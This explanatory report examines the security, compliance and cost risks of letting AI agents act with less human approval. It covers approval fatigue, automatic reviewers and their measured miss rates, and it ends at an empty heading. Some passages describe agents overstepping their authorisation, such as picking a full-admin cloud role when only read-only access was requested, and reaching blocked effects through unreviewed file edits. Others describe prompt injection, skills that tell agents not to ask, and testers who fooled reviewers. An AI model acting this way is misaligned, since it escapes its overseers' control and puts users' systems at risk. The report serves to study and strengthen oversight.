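# Security, compliance and cost risks for companies that give AI agents more autonomy and less human oversight

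## What is an AI agent, and what do autonomy and oversight mean inside a company?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses again. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, screen transactions and update records. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft on how banks could vouch for their agents, cites the American bank BNY, which reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents, and the payments company Stripe, which each week merges more than 1,300 code changes written by agents and reviewed by humans.

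Autonomy is how much an agent may do before a person decides. Human oversight is any point at which a person can inspect, approve, stop or reverse what the agent does. A company that removes such points gets faster work and saves staff time, but it also changes how much it can expect to lose through security failures, breaches of the law and the cost of running the agents. Whether those expected losses rise depends on what the agent can access and how well people were checking it before.

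Researchers and companies have not agreed on a definition of "agent". In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare two developers' definitions. OpenAI stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, defines agents more broadly as systems that perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy. It reserves the term "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that work over long periods with little supervision.

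*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) probably gives the most practical account of an agent for a company. It treats an agent as a model plus its surroundings: a control loop, an interface, stored information and a set of permissions. The developer builds the model, and the deployer, the company that puts the agent to use, decides much of the rest. An agent's permissions may therefore not match its model's ability, and even a weak model may have access to everything.

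### The agent loop

Anthropic documents the loop inside its coding agent, and Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, does the same for OpenAI's. The two accounts match closely:

1. A person or a program states a goal. The surrounding software, which engineers call the harness, adds standing instructions and a description of each tool that the model may request.
2. The model reads this text and produces either an answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command to run or a record to look up.
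3. The harness runs the tool call, unless a rule or a person blocks it.
4. The harness adds the result to the text that the model has already read.
5. The model reads the longer text and takes the next step. The loop ends when it replies without requesting a tool.

In Anthropic's worked example, a person asks a model to fix the failing tests in one file of a program. The model calls a tool to run the tests, and three fail. It reads two files, edits one of them and runs the tests again. All three now pass, and the model writes a one-line report. The one-sentence request led to five tool calls, and a harder task can take dozens or hundreds.

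A chatbot that only answers stops at step 2. Its mistakes do harm when a person reads the answer and acts on it. An agent's tool calls change files, accounts and databases directly, so a mistake can take effect before anyone sees it.

The harness adds tool results to the same text that holds the agent's goal, so the model reads a web page or a customer's email alongside the company's own instructions. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the agent will read and the agent can end up doing the attacker's task instead of its user's.

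The text also keeps growing, and the harness sends all of it to the model at every step. If each step adds one unit of text, the harness sends 55 units in total over ten steps and 5,050 over a hundred, so ten times the steps take about ninety times the text. Providers measure and bill this text in tokens, units about the size of a short word. Bolin accepts that the total text sent grows quadratically, but points out that caching lets the provider reuse earlier computation, so the work of running the model grows roughly linearly.

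A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation nears that limit, the harness replaces older messages with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. For example, the summary could omit an early instruction to stay away from the production system, the live system that customers or staff depend on. Anthropic advises keeping lasting rules in a separate file, which the harness sends again with every request.

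### Where a company sets autonomy

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of actions it can take, from its autonomy, the freedom to decide when and how to act. In practice, a company adjusts both through the same few settings, starting with the tools it connects to the agent. An agent may work only in a sealed test area, reach internal databases, or call outside services, with either read-only or read-and-write access in each case. IMDA singles out agents that operate a whole computer and browser, because they can do whatever a person at that computer could do.

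Tool settings are easy to misread. Anthropic's software has a list of tools that an agent can run without asking anyone. Tools not on that list are still available, and calls to them that need approval go to the approval mode the company has chosen. To block a tool, the company must put it on a different list. The protective sandbox in OpenAI's coding agent is similarly easy to misread. According to Bolin, it covers only the built-in command tool, and tools that a company adds from outside must enforce their own limits.

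An agent's permissions are what its account technically allows it to do, regardless of its instructions. They come with a credential, which is a password, key or access token that opens a system. A written policy may limit an agent to reading data while its credential also allows it to write data. Hsu and colleagues propose that a bank record any such conflict and then test what the agent can actually do. IMDA recommends that each agent have its own identity and that no user be able to give an agent more permissions than the user has. This is awkward to implement because existing access systems are built for individual users with fixed permissions, while an agent may act for several people at once or start other agents to help it.

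Approval prompts ask a person to allow one proposed action before it runs. IMDA would place them before high-stakes or irreversible steps, such as deleting data or making payments, and before unusual actions, such as an agent opening a database outside its job. Anthropic's software can show these prompts or skip them, and Anthropic reserves the skipping mode for isolated environments. If the person refuses, the model receives the refusal as a tool result and typically reports that it could not proceed or tries a different approach, so the person may soon be asked to approve another action with the same aim.

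The last setting is how long the agent may run. A company can cap the number of passes through the loop or the money spent. With neither cap, Anthropic's agent continues until the model stops requesting tools, which can take a long time on a vague task such as "improve this codebase". The software checks the spending cap after each response arrives, so the final bill can exceed it by the price of one response, plus whatever any helper agents spend before they stop.

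### Four degrees of autonomy

The most convenient scale for autonomy is in the OECD's (2022) framework for classifying AI systems, and it comes from aviation research. It sorts systems by what has to happen before a recommendation becomes an action.

| Action autonomy | Also called | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Human support | Recommends, and cannot act | Uses or ignores the recommendation |
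| Low | Human in the loop | Acts if the person agrees | Approves or refuses |
| Medium | Human on the loop | Acts unless the person vetoes | Watches, and may veto |
| High | Human out of the loop | Acts | Takes no part in the action |

In a presentation of the framework, the OECD rates a bank's credit-scoring system as having medium autonomy. Agents are harder to rate because one agent can have different degrees of autonomy for different tasks. It may look up records with nobody involved, send routine emails unless someone objects, and wait for approval before it pays an invoice. IMDA's list of arrangements allows for this by including agents that need approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount.

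The scale also leaves out human oversight after an action. A company can give an agent high action autonomy, letting it act alone, and still audit its work the next morning or reverse its mistakes.

### Formal and actual autonomy

A company's settings determine an agent's formal autonomy. Its actual autonomy depends on how people use the chances to intervene that those settings provide. If a clerk approves every request within a second, the agent in effect decides alone, even though the settings require human approval.

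Hsu and colleagues build this difference into their own five-tier classification. In one tier, a person approves every material action. A bank could claim that tier only if its approval logs showed reviewers taking time over proposals and sometimes editing or rejecting them. If the logs showed reviewers accepting proposals reflexively, the deployment would move up a tier, which covers agents that handle a whole task and ask for help only when they are uncertain or a defined hazard arises.

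Logs alone are ambiguous evidence, though, because quick approvals and few rejections could mean either that nobody is reading the proposals or that the agent is good and the cases are easy. The draft's other suggestion, which distinguishes these explanations better, is to insert materially wrong proposals, intercept them before they can do damage, and count how many the reviewers catch. There is a separate empirical literature on how often reviewers catch real errors.

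The same gap can appear wherever a safeguard exists mainly on paper. Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. Hsu and colleagues go further and argue that a well-built agent may be safer without a person approving its actions as they happen, if software confines it to a tested safe state when something fails, than an agent that relies on an inattentive person. They base this argument on design and older research on automation, and their draft does not measure it.

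### Three exposures, and one refund agent

Security exposure is the loss a company can expect when an agent's access leads to stolen or leaked data, misdirected money, or damaged systems. This includes losses from both attacks and the agent's own errors, because a deleted database costs much the same either way. Compliance exposure is the expected loss from breaking laws, regulations or contracts, including fines, compensation and legal claims. The UK's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), treats a company as responsible for its agents just as it is for its employees, and its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) mentions fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Cost exposure is the expected loss from spending on the agent itself, through tokens, paid tools and supervisors' time. One event can create more than one type of exposure, such as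 a leak of customer records that also breaches privacy law.

A British online retailer might use an agent to handle refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, compares the case with the returns policy and the customer's legal rights, and decides. The CMA also gives a hypothetical example of a refund agent, which does not always take the company's extended returns policy into account.

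With no action autonomy, the agent writes a recommendation and a clerk makes the payment in a separate system. An attacker who hides instructions in a complaint can skew the recommendation but cannot make the agent move money, because the agent's account has no access to the payment system. If the agent wrongly recommends a refusal, the customer is harmed only if the clerk adopts it, and the company is then responsible. The retailer pays for few tokens per case but a good deal of the clerk's time.

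At low autonomy, the agent prepares the refund and pays it once the clerk clicks "approve". Its credential now gives it access to the payment system, so security depends on the clerk noticing a fraudulent request. Compliance also depends on the clerk's review, since a clerk who approves by reflex signs off on the agent's mistakes without catching them. Staff spend less time on each case, and token spending stays modest because the agent keeps stopping to wait for the clerk.

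If the retailer moves to medium autonomy, the agent's decisions take effect after an hour unless a clerk steps in. When nobody checks in time, for instance at three in the morning, fraudulent refunds go through and wrongful refusals reach customers. The agent also no longer waits for a clerk, so if it gets stuck repeating a failed lookup, it keeps using tokens until somebody notices or a limit stops it.

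At high autonomy, no person is involved before the agent makes a payment. An attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it until it hits a payment limit or triggers an alert. If the agent misreads the returns policy, the mistake affects every customer it applies to, and the retailer finds out from complaints or from the regular review by an experienced person that the CMA recommends. The retailer no longer pays staff to check each case, so the run limits become the main restraint on the token bill.

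The retailer can change these outcomes without changing the agent's level of autonomy. If the payment system rejects any refund above £50 and stops after 200 refunds a day, a fully autonomous agent can pay out at most £10,000 a day in error. If an agent needs a clerk's approval but its credential has no refund limit, one careless click could lose more than that. Hsu and colleagues make a similar comparison for banks. Considering only the action, they rate a fully autonomous agent that only reads data as lower risk than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval, though they add that access to sensitive data can materially raise the read-only agent's risk.

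## How much autonomy do people now give their agents?

People who use coding agents are letting them work for longer and approving fewer actions individually. Many now watch and interrupt instead, but logs do not record who was watching, so it is harder to tell how much less they supervise. Few measurements exist for other kinds of work.

The most detailed evidence is in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of millions of interactions. Some came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the company can follow whole sessions. The rest came from its public API, which other companies use to connect their software to its models. There Anthropic sees thousands of customers' agents, but only one tool call at a time. Anthropic has records that no outside researcher can get, but it also sells both products and benefits if customers are comfortable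 with autonomy.

### Longer runs and fewer approvals

Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code, from when the agent started work until it finished, it asked a question or the user interrupted it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months, but the longest turns got longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It then fell somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suspects that a doubling of the user base and the end of holiday hobby projects both contributed to the decline.

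Turn length rose smoothly, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that people gradually trusted the agent with bigger jobs, and that its models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. This is plausible, but turn length is a rough proxy for autonomy. Faster models shorten turns and harder tasks lengthen them, even if people supervise the agent just as closely.

Approval settings are more direct evidence. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran Claude Code with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Growing trust may explain only part of the increase. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted more autonomy from the start. Claude Code also required manual approval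 by default at the time, so some of the increase may come from people taking a while to change the setting.

Anthropic's own staff moved in the same direction. From August to December 2025, their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Few companies that deploy the agent have staff who know it as well as Anthropic's do.

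### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users interrupt their agents in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for people with around ten sessions, so they are probably not just paying less attention. A person who approves each action can refuse the next one and rarely needs to interrupt. Once approval is off, interrupting is the main way to stop the agent during a turn. On the OECD's scale, these experienced users have moved from "in the loop" to "on the loop".

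Refusing an approval prompt stops an action before it happens, while interrupting an agent leaves the user to undo whatever it has already done. Undoing a code edit is usually easy if an earlier version still exists, but undoing a sent email or a payment may be impossible.

The amount of supervision may have fallen too, because interruptions per turn do not account for how many actions the agent takes in a turn. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, reports that a typical prompt set off about five actions when the user was a novice at the task and about twelve when the user was an expert. The two studies cannot be combined exactly, because expertise at a task is different from experience with the product. But if experienced users' turns are longer by a similar ratio, they interrupt somewhat less often per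 action than beginners do.

Most of the common reasons for interrupting an agent had more to do with getting the work done than with preventing harm. In Anthropic's February sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Of all the agent's stops, 35% offered the user a choice of approaches, and only 11% requested approval or confirmation. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

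People have kept more control over goals than over methods. In the June study, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. A company's security depends heavily on the execution decisions, because a bad command can do damage even when the goal is sensible.

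Data from the public API show a similar pattern across many companies' agents. Some form of human involvement was visible in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Overall, Anthropic estimated that 73% of calls had some form of human involvement and that 0.8% were irreversible, or about 8,000 in a sample of nearly a million. A model classified the calls and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none, so the true share may be lower than 73%. However, Anthropic cannot see any review that customers carry out later in their own systems.

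### Permission settings and the new default

By the summer of 2026, many users had set up Claude Code so that it seldom needed their permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one allow-rule for shell commands, a standing permission to run matching commands without a prompt. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

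Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users have a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% have one allowing any program in a language such as Python. It considers the two essentially equivalent, since a Python program can do most of what a shell command can. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users, in which case about 48% of active users have such broad permissions, or only of those who had written a rule, in which case about 24% do.

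A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Users approved 97% of the permission prompts they saw. In an experiment with paid testers, an automatic reviewer blocked far more of the dangerous commands than people did. Anthropic used these results to justify a new default.

An automatic reviewer is a second model that allows or blocks an agent's proposed actions in place of a person. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making this kind of review the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscriptions, under the name "auto mode" (Hall, 2026, in *PSA*). The reviewer looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. If it blocks one, the agent tries another route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Administrators can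 set a different default or turn the mode off.

Auto mode takes a person out of most decisions for users who used to read every prompt, but it adds a check for those who ran the agent with checks off. It also sets aside very broad allow-rules, so commands that used to run unexamined now go to the reviewer. Gusto, an American software company, adopted it partly because its engineers were so tired of prompts that they were bypassing permissions entirely. The new default may therefore give agents more autonomy when their users are careful and less when their users are careless. The net effect depends on how many users in each group switch, which Anthropic could not have known when it announced the change a week beforehand.

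*Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic (Vorwerck, 2026), reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Some of that increase comes simply from having fewer approval prompts, since each one was itself an interruption. The figure therefore doesn't mean that people supervise the agent one-ninth as much.

Vorwerck's interviews with customers better show what companies do with the extra autonomy. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, an engineer started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three proposed code changes when it stopped at 5 a.m. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, gave Claude Code to all 550 employees and connected it to its sales, customer support and data systems. Its platform engineering manager does not let the automatic reviewer approve emails or Slack messages. A cloud engineer at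 Gusto goes back to checking each tool call by hand when working on live infrastructure. Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, so they are poor evidence of how common such precautions are. But the interviews show people setting autonomy separately for different actions, in line with IMDA's advice to keep approval for the most consequential steps.

Automatic review is becoming the default more slowly for larger customers. In August Anthropic left it optional for its Enterprise plan and for customers who reach its models through the API or cloud providers, but planned to make it the default there within about a month. In an update on 22 October, it said that most of its apps would get the new default on the smaller plans the following week. Enterprise administrators would receive an email before their organisations switched, so the change had not yet reached them. The switch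 may affect many people who do not write code, since Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026) announced general availability for a product that combines its chatbot with Cowork, an agent for office work.

### Instructions not to ask

Companies can also increase an agent's autonomy without changing its settings, by giving it instructions that someone else wrote. Many agents load "skills", reusable packages of instructions for a particular job such as publishing a software release. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (Sanko and Tian, 2026) searched 1.53 million distinct English-language skills from public code repositories for lines that reduce human control, such as instructions to proceed without confirmation, to keep going until the job is done, or to run a command with a flag that answers "yes" to every question.

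About one skill in seventeen contained a line that loosens oversight, and about 70% of those lines applied unconditionally, not just in settings such as automated tests. Instructions that add oversight were more common, appearing in about one skill in six. Both counts come from an automatic classifier. In testing, it missed about four in ten of the lines that loosen oversight, so one in seventeen is probably too low.

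Skills that run shell commands or install software were more likely than others to loosen oversight, even after Sanko and Tian allowed for how much of each skill was about oversight. These skills were no more likely to contain compensating safeguards. A few widely copied skills accounted for much of the spread of instructions that loosen oversight, and people who adapted a skill rarely changed its oversight instructions. A company that copies a skill could therefore easily acquire a "do not ask" rule that none of its staff decided on.

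A line like this matters more when the only safeguard is an instruction to ask first, because a contrary instruction may be enough to remove it. Text in a skill cannot simply switch off an approval prompt that the harness enforces. Sanko and Tian's file count does not measure how often agents load these skills or obey them.

### Why longer tasks make step-by-step approval impractical

Part of the pressure to drop approvals comes from agents' growing ability to do long tasks. The nonprofit evaluator METR measures this with a "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human expert time, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). METR put the horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, added to its chart in August 2025, and at nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, added that December. The original chart showed the length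 of task doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the chart with tasks that take people far longer and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

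Agents typically complete tasks several times faster than people do, so a five-hour horizon does not mean that an agent works alone for five hours. They still take many actions, though. If Nuro's overnight agent had taken one action a minute and needed approval for each, somebody would have had to answer 420 prompts between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. If the agent had instead waited for the engineer to return, most of the benefit of running it overnight would have been lost.

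A model with a long time horizon can still be unreliable, because its 50% horizon is by definition the task length at which it fails half the time. Some of these failures depend on the particular task. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent running the older model GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. A company can therefore learn something by testing an agent repeatedly on the company's own tasks before deciding to stop checking each step. Those results are a much better basis for the decision than an average score on someone else's tasks.

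The exact time horizons are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human completion times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This hardly weakens the argument about approvals, which depends mainly on the trend.

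### How far the coding evidence applies elsewhere

METR's tasks are mostly software work with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do worse when work is messier. The November update included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none of the models met the standard the group expects of its employees.

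The commentator Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons (the length of task an agent can complete at a given success rate) extrapolated from METR's results with data on research work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Even if those ratios are too high, a company would be unwise to use an agent's benchmark horizon to decide how much autonomy to give it in ordinary work.

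Agents were also still concentrated in software early this year. Software accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's February sample, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. The title of The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* overstates this concentration, since about half the calls came from outside software. Software's share of deployments may be smaller still, because counting tool calls favours coding, where one job can involve dozens of small edits.

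People now use coding agents for more than writing code. Anthropic found that between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%, and the share spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubled to about 20%. Testing may catch a mistake in draft code before it causes harm, but a deployment mistake can reach a production system immediately.

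The shift from approving to interrupting probably won't carry over unchanged from software to other fields. A programmer can run the tests, compare two versions and discard a bad one before release, but the retailer's clerk has no equivalent test for whether refusing a refund was lawful. Checking may take the clerk as long as deciding the case from scratch. Anthropic notes that the effort of checking could make trust grow more slowly in fields such as law, medicine and finance, but it leaves open whether they will follow the same path as software. The difficulty of checking could also have the opposite effect, by tempting staff to accept an agent's work unchecked.

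There is little survey evidence to help settle this. In a 2025 survey of practitioners cited by Anthropic, Pan and colleagues found that agents in production tended to be simple and supervised by people, but the survey predates most of the changes in settings and defaults described above. A company with agents in customer service or finance has no good outside figure for how closely staff in similar jobs supervise theirs. It would learn more from its own approval and interruption logs than from the Claude Code percentages.

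## Do human approvals catch dangerous actions?

How much protection a company loses by removing approval prompts depends on how often people refuse dangerous actions when prompted. In an experiment that Anthropic ran through a research vendor, people refused about one in seven dangerous actions, while an automatic reviewer blocked almost nine in ten. In small independent studies, people refused closer to half when shown ordinary prompts, though the study conditions probably raised that rate.

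If a company's staff approve actions by habit, switching to an automatic reviewer therefore probably reduces its risk, at least for plainly dangerous actions. Dropping approval without replacing it increases risk, though perhaps by less than the company fears. The argument for a careful human check is still fairly strong for the few actions that could do serious damage.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading approval prompts after answering many of them. Anthropic treats the 97% approval rate in Claude Code as a sign of it, but accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. By comparison, Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans for a whole job, but only 3% of its requests to take a single action.

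The contrast suggests that the same users can be critical when they have something they can judge. But a plan is also written in ordinary prose and arrives before any work has started, unlike a command, and a user may reject it because they prefer another design, not because it is unsafe. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that the developers also controlled agents by setting limits beforehand, planning jointly with the agent, monitoring it and reviewing the finished work. A developer who has already argued over the plan may reasonably approve the individual steps with little scrutiny.

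A high approval rate may only mean that most requests were harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which cannot get tired, approves 99.1% of the requests it receives. Doctors' responses to drug-safety alerts are similarly hard to interpret. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Expert assessors judged between 29.4% and 100% of those overrides appropriate, depending on the study and the type of alert.

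How people avoid prompts is better evidence. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that people may keep approving requests out of habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, and not necessarily because they trust the agent more. One interviewee had refused several requests, but the agent carried on another way, and they could no longer tell whether it respected the limits they had set.

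Some approval prompts don't give even an attentive user enough information to spot the danger. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent run everything without asking. In 31 cases, some of which overlap with those 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The reports only cover cases where damage occurred, so they don't show how often prompts prevented it.

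### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To test whether people read approval prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving the command did not run it, since only the text had changed. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automatic reviewer.

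The human testers stopped the dangerous command 143 times (13.6%), while the automatic reviewer stopped it 937 times (89.0%). Both stopped it in 137 cases, only the reviewer did in 800, only the testers did in 6, and neither did in the remaining 110.

| | Person stopped it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic reviewer stopped it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automatic reviewer allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
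| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a company had used both checks and let either one block a command, it would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. That is 0.6 percentage points more than the automatic reviewer alone and 76 points more than the person alone.

People were also less likely to stop the commands that the automatic reviewer missed. They stopped 6 of the 116 commands it let through, but would have stopped about 16 if their catches had been unrelated to the reviewer's. Presumably these commands looked more innocent to people too. This calculation assumes that a person working alongside an automatic reviewer behaves like a person working alone, which the experiment did not test. Someone who sees only a few prompts a day may read them carefully, or may assume that the software has already caught anything serious.

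Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in the session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue well, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people at different points in the session. Those who had reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through prompts quickly from the start.

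People guarding their own systems would probably stop more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. The testers had nothing at stake, and some may have reasonably assumed that no command could do any harm in a test environment. Anthropic also sells the automatic reviewer that outperformed them. But even if real stakes tripled the human rate to about 41%, the reviewer would still stop more than twice as many of these commands.

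The experiment also gives a rough estimate of how much protection a company loses if it removes human approval without replacing it. Human approval would have let through 910 of the 1,053 commands, and the automatic reviewer 116. With no check, all 1,053 would have gone ahead, about 16% more than with human approval.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two arrangements in real use, using Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It included only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored each session on how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 was a reversible mistake in a local workspace, 7 was damage such as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 was irreversible harm to the whole company.

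Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action at level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions with automatic review. The gap persisted at every severity level Anthropic examined.

This comparison involved real stakes, unlike the experiment, but it is much weaker evidence of cause. Users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems had flagged 1,000 of every 100,000 manually approved sessions and 3,000 of every 100,000 automatically reviewed ones, the same percentages would mean 63 seriously harmful sessions under manual approval and 72 under automatic review, reversing the ranking. Anthropic gives no flagging rates that would rule this out. The scores also come from a model, and a rate per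 session doesn't show how total harm changes when agents do more work.

The result is still a useful check on the experiment. If manual approval were a strong safeguard in practice, there would probably be some sign of it here, but the figures suggest the opposite.

### How an automatic reviewer decides

Since version 2.1.283, Claude Code has started in auto mode on every plan unless someone has set it otherwise, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Large companies may therefore depend on its automatic reviewer without having deliberately chosen it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design, which sends each proposed action through up to three filters:

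1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file or searching text, go ahead at once. So do actions that match a narrow rule the user has written.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead without review, on the grounds that people can inspect and undo them later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the reviewing model, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

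The reviewing model decides in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, with an instruction to block when in doubt. If it would block the action, it reviews the same material again and reasons through the case before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so Anthropic runs the slower second stage only occasionally.

The model receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that a claim such as "the user already approved this" cannot influence the model's decision. Anthropic also removes the results of tool calls, because they may contain an attacker's instructions. As a result, the model sometimes lacks a relevant fact. If an agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the model cannot determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

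The reviewer then checks the action's likely effect against more than twenty rules, which cover actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the company, weakening security settings and skipping checks on shared systems. It also assesses whether the user authorised this particular action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help with the task. In one case inside Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The reviewer blocked the action because the role went far beyond the request. After repeated blocks, the software normally returns the decision to the user, but it ends the run if the agent is running without a user interface.

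In OpenAI's version, the coding agent works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area, and only actions that would leave it need review. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the automatic reviewer, which approved 713. The agent found another way to proceed after four of the seven refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

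### What automatic reviewers miss

In its March 2026 evaluation, Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached. The reviewer blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions. At that rate, it would needlessly block one or two actions in an overnight run of 420. It missed 17% of the overreaching actions, or about nine of the 52. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

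The 52 cases may also be easier than average. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. When one user said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The quick first stage missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions, but it also blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for far fewer interruptions, but a company with more to lose might accept more interruptions to reduce misses.

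*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested the same product on 128 deliberately vague prompts. The user's aim was clear, but the exact target, the extent of possible damage or the level of risk was not. The system missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. The reviewing model never sees edits inside the project folder, which made up more than a third of all actions that changed anything. Agents often used these edits to get the same effect as a command the model would have reviewed.

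Even among the 160 actions the model examined, it missed 70.3% of those that overstepped. It blocked the other 29.7%, along with 31.9% of the acceptable actions, so on this set its decisions barely distinguished the two. Ji and colleagues present this as a stress test that doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, which seems right, since most real requests are less ambiguous. But vague requests are common enough in offices that a deployer should not assume the 89% from the tester experiment applies to them.

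Anthropic has since changed the reviewer. It had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attack the reviewer with synthetic cases for two weeks, and then gave the reviewer more context, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never seen some of these attacks, which makes the improvement more credible, but the test covered only deliberate attacks, not vague instructions from a well-meaning employee.

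OpenAI's figures are similar, with its reviewer refusing 90.3% of synthetic overreaching actions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers sometimes misled the reviewer into approving commands, and that it never sees what an agent does inside the sandbox. They do not expect this kind of reviewer ever to offer firm guarantees.

### Independent studies of human reviewers

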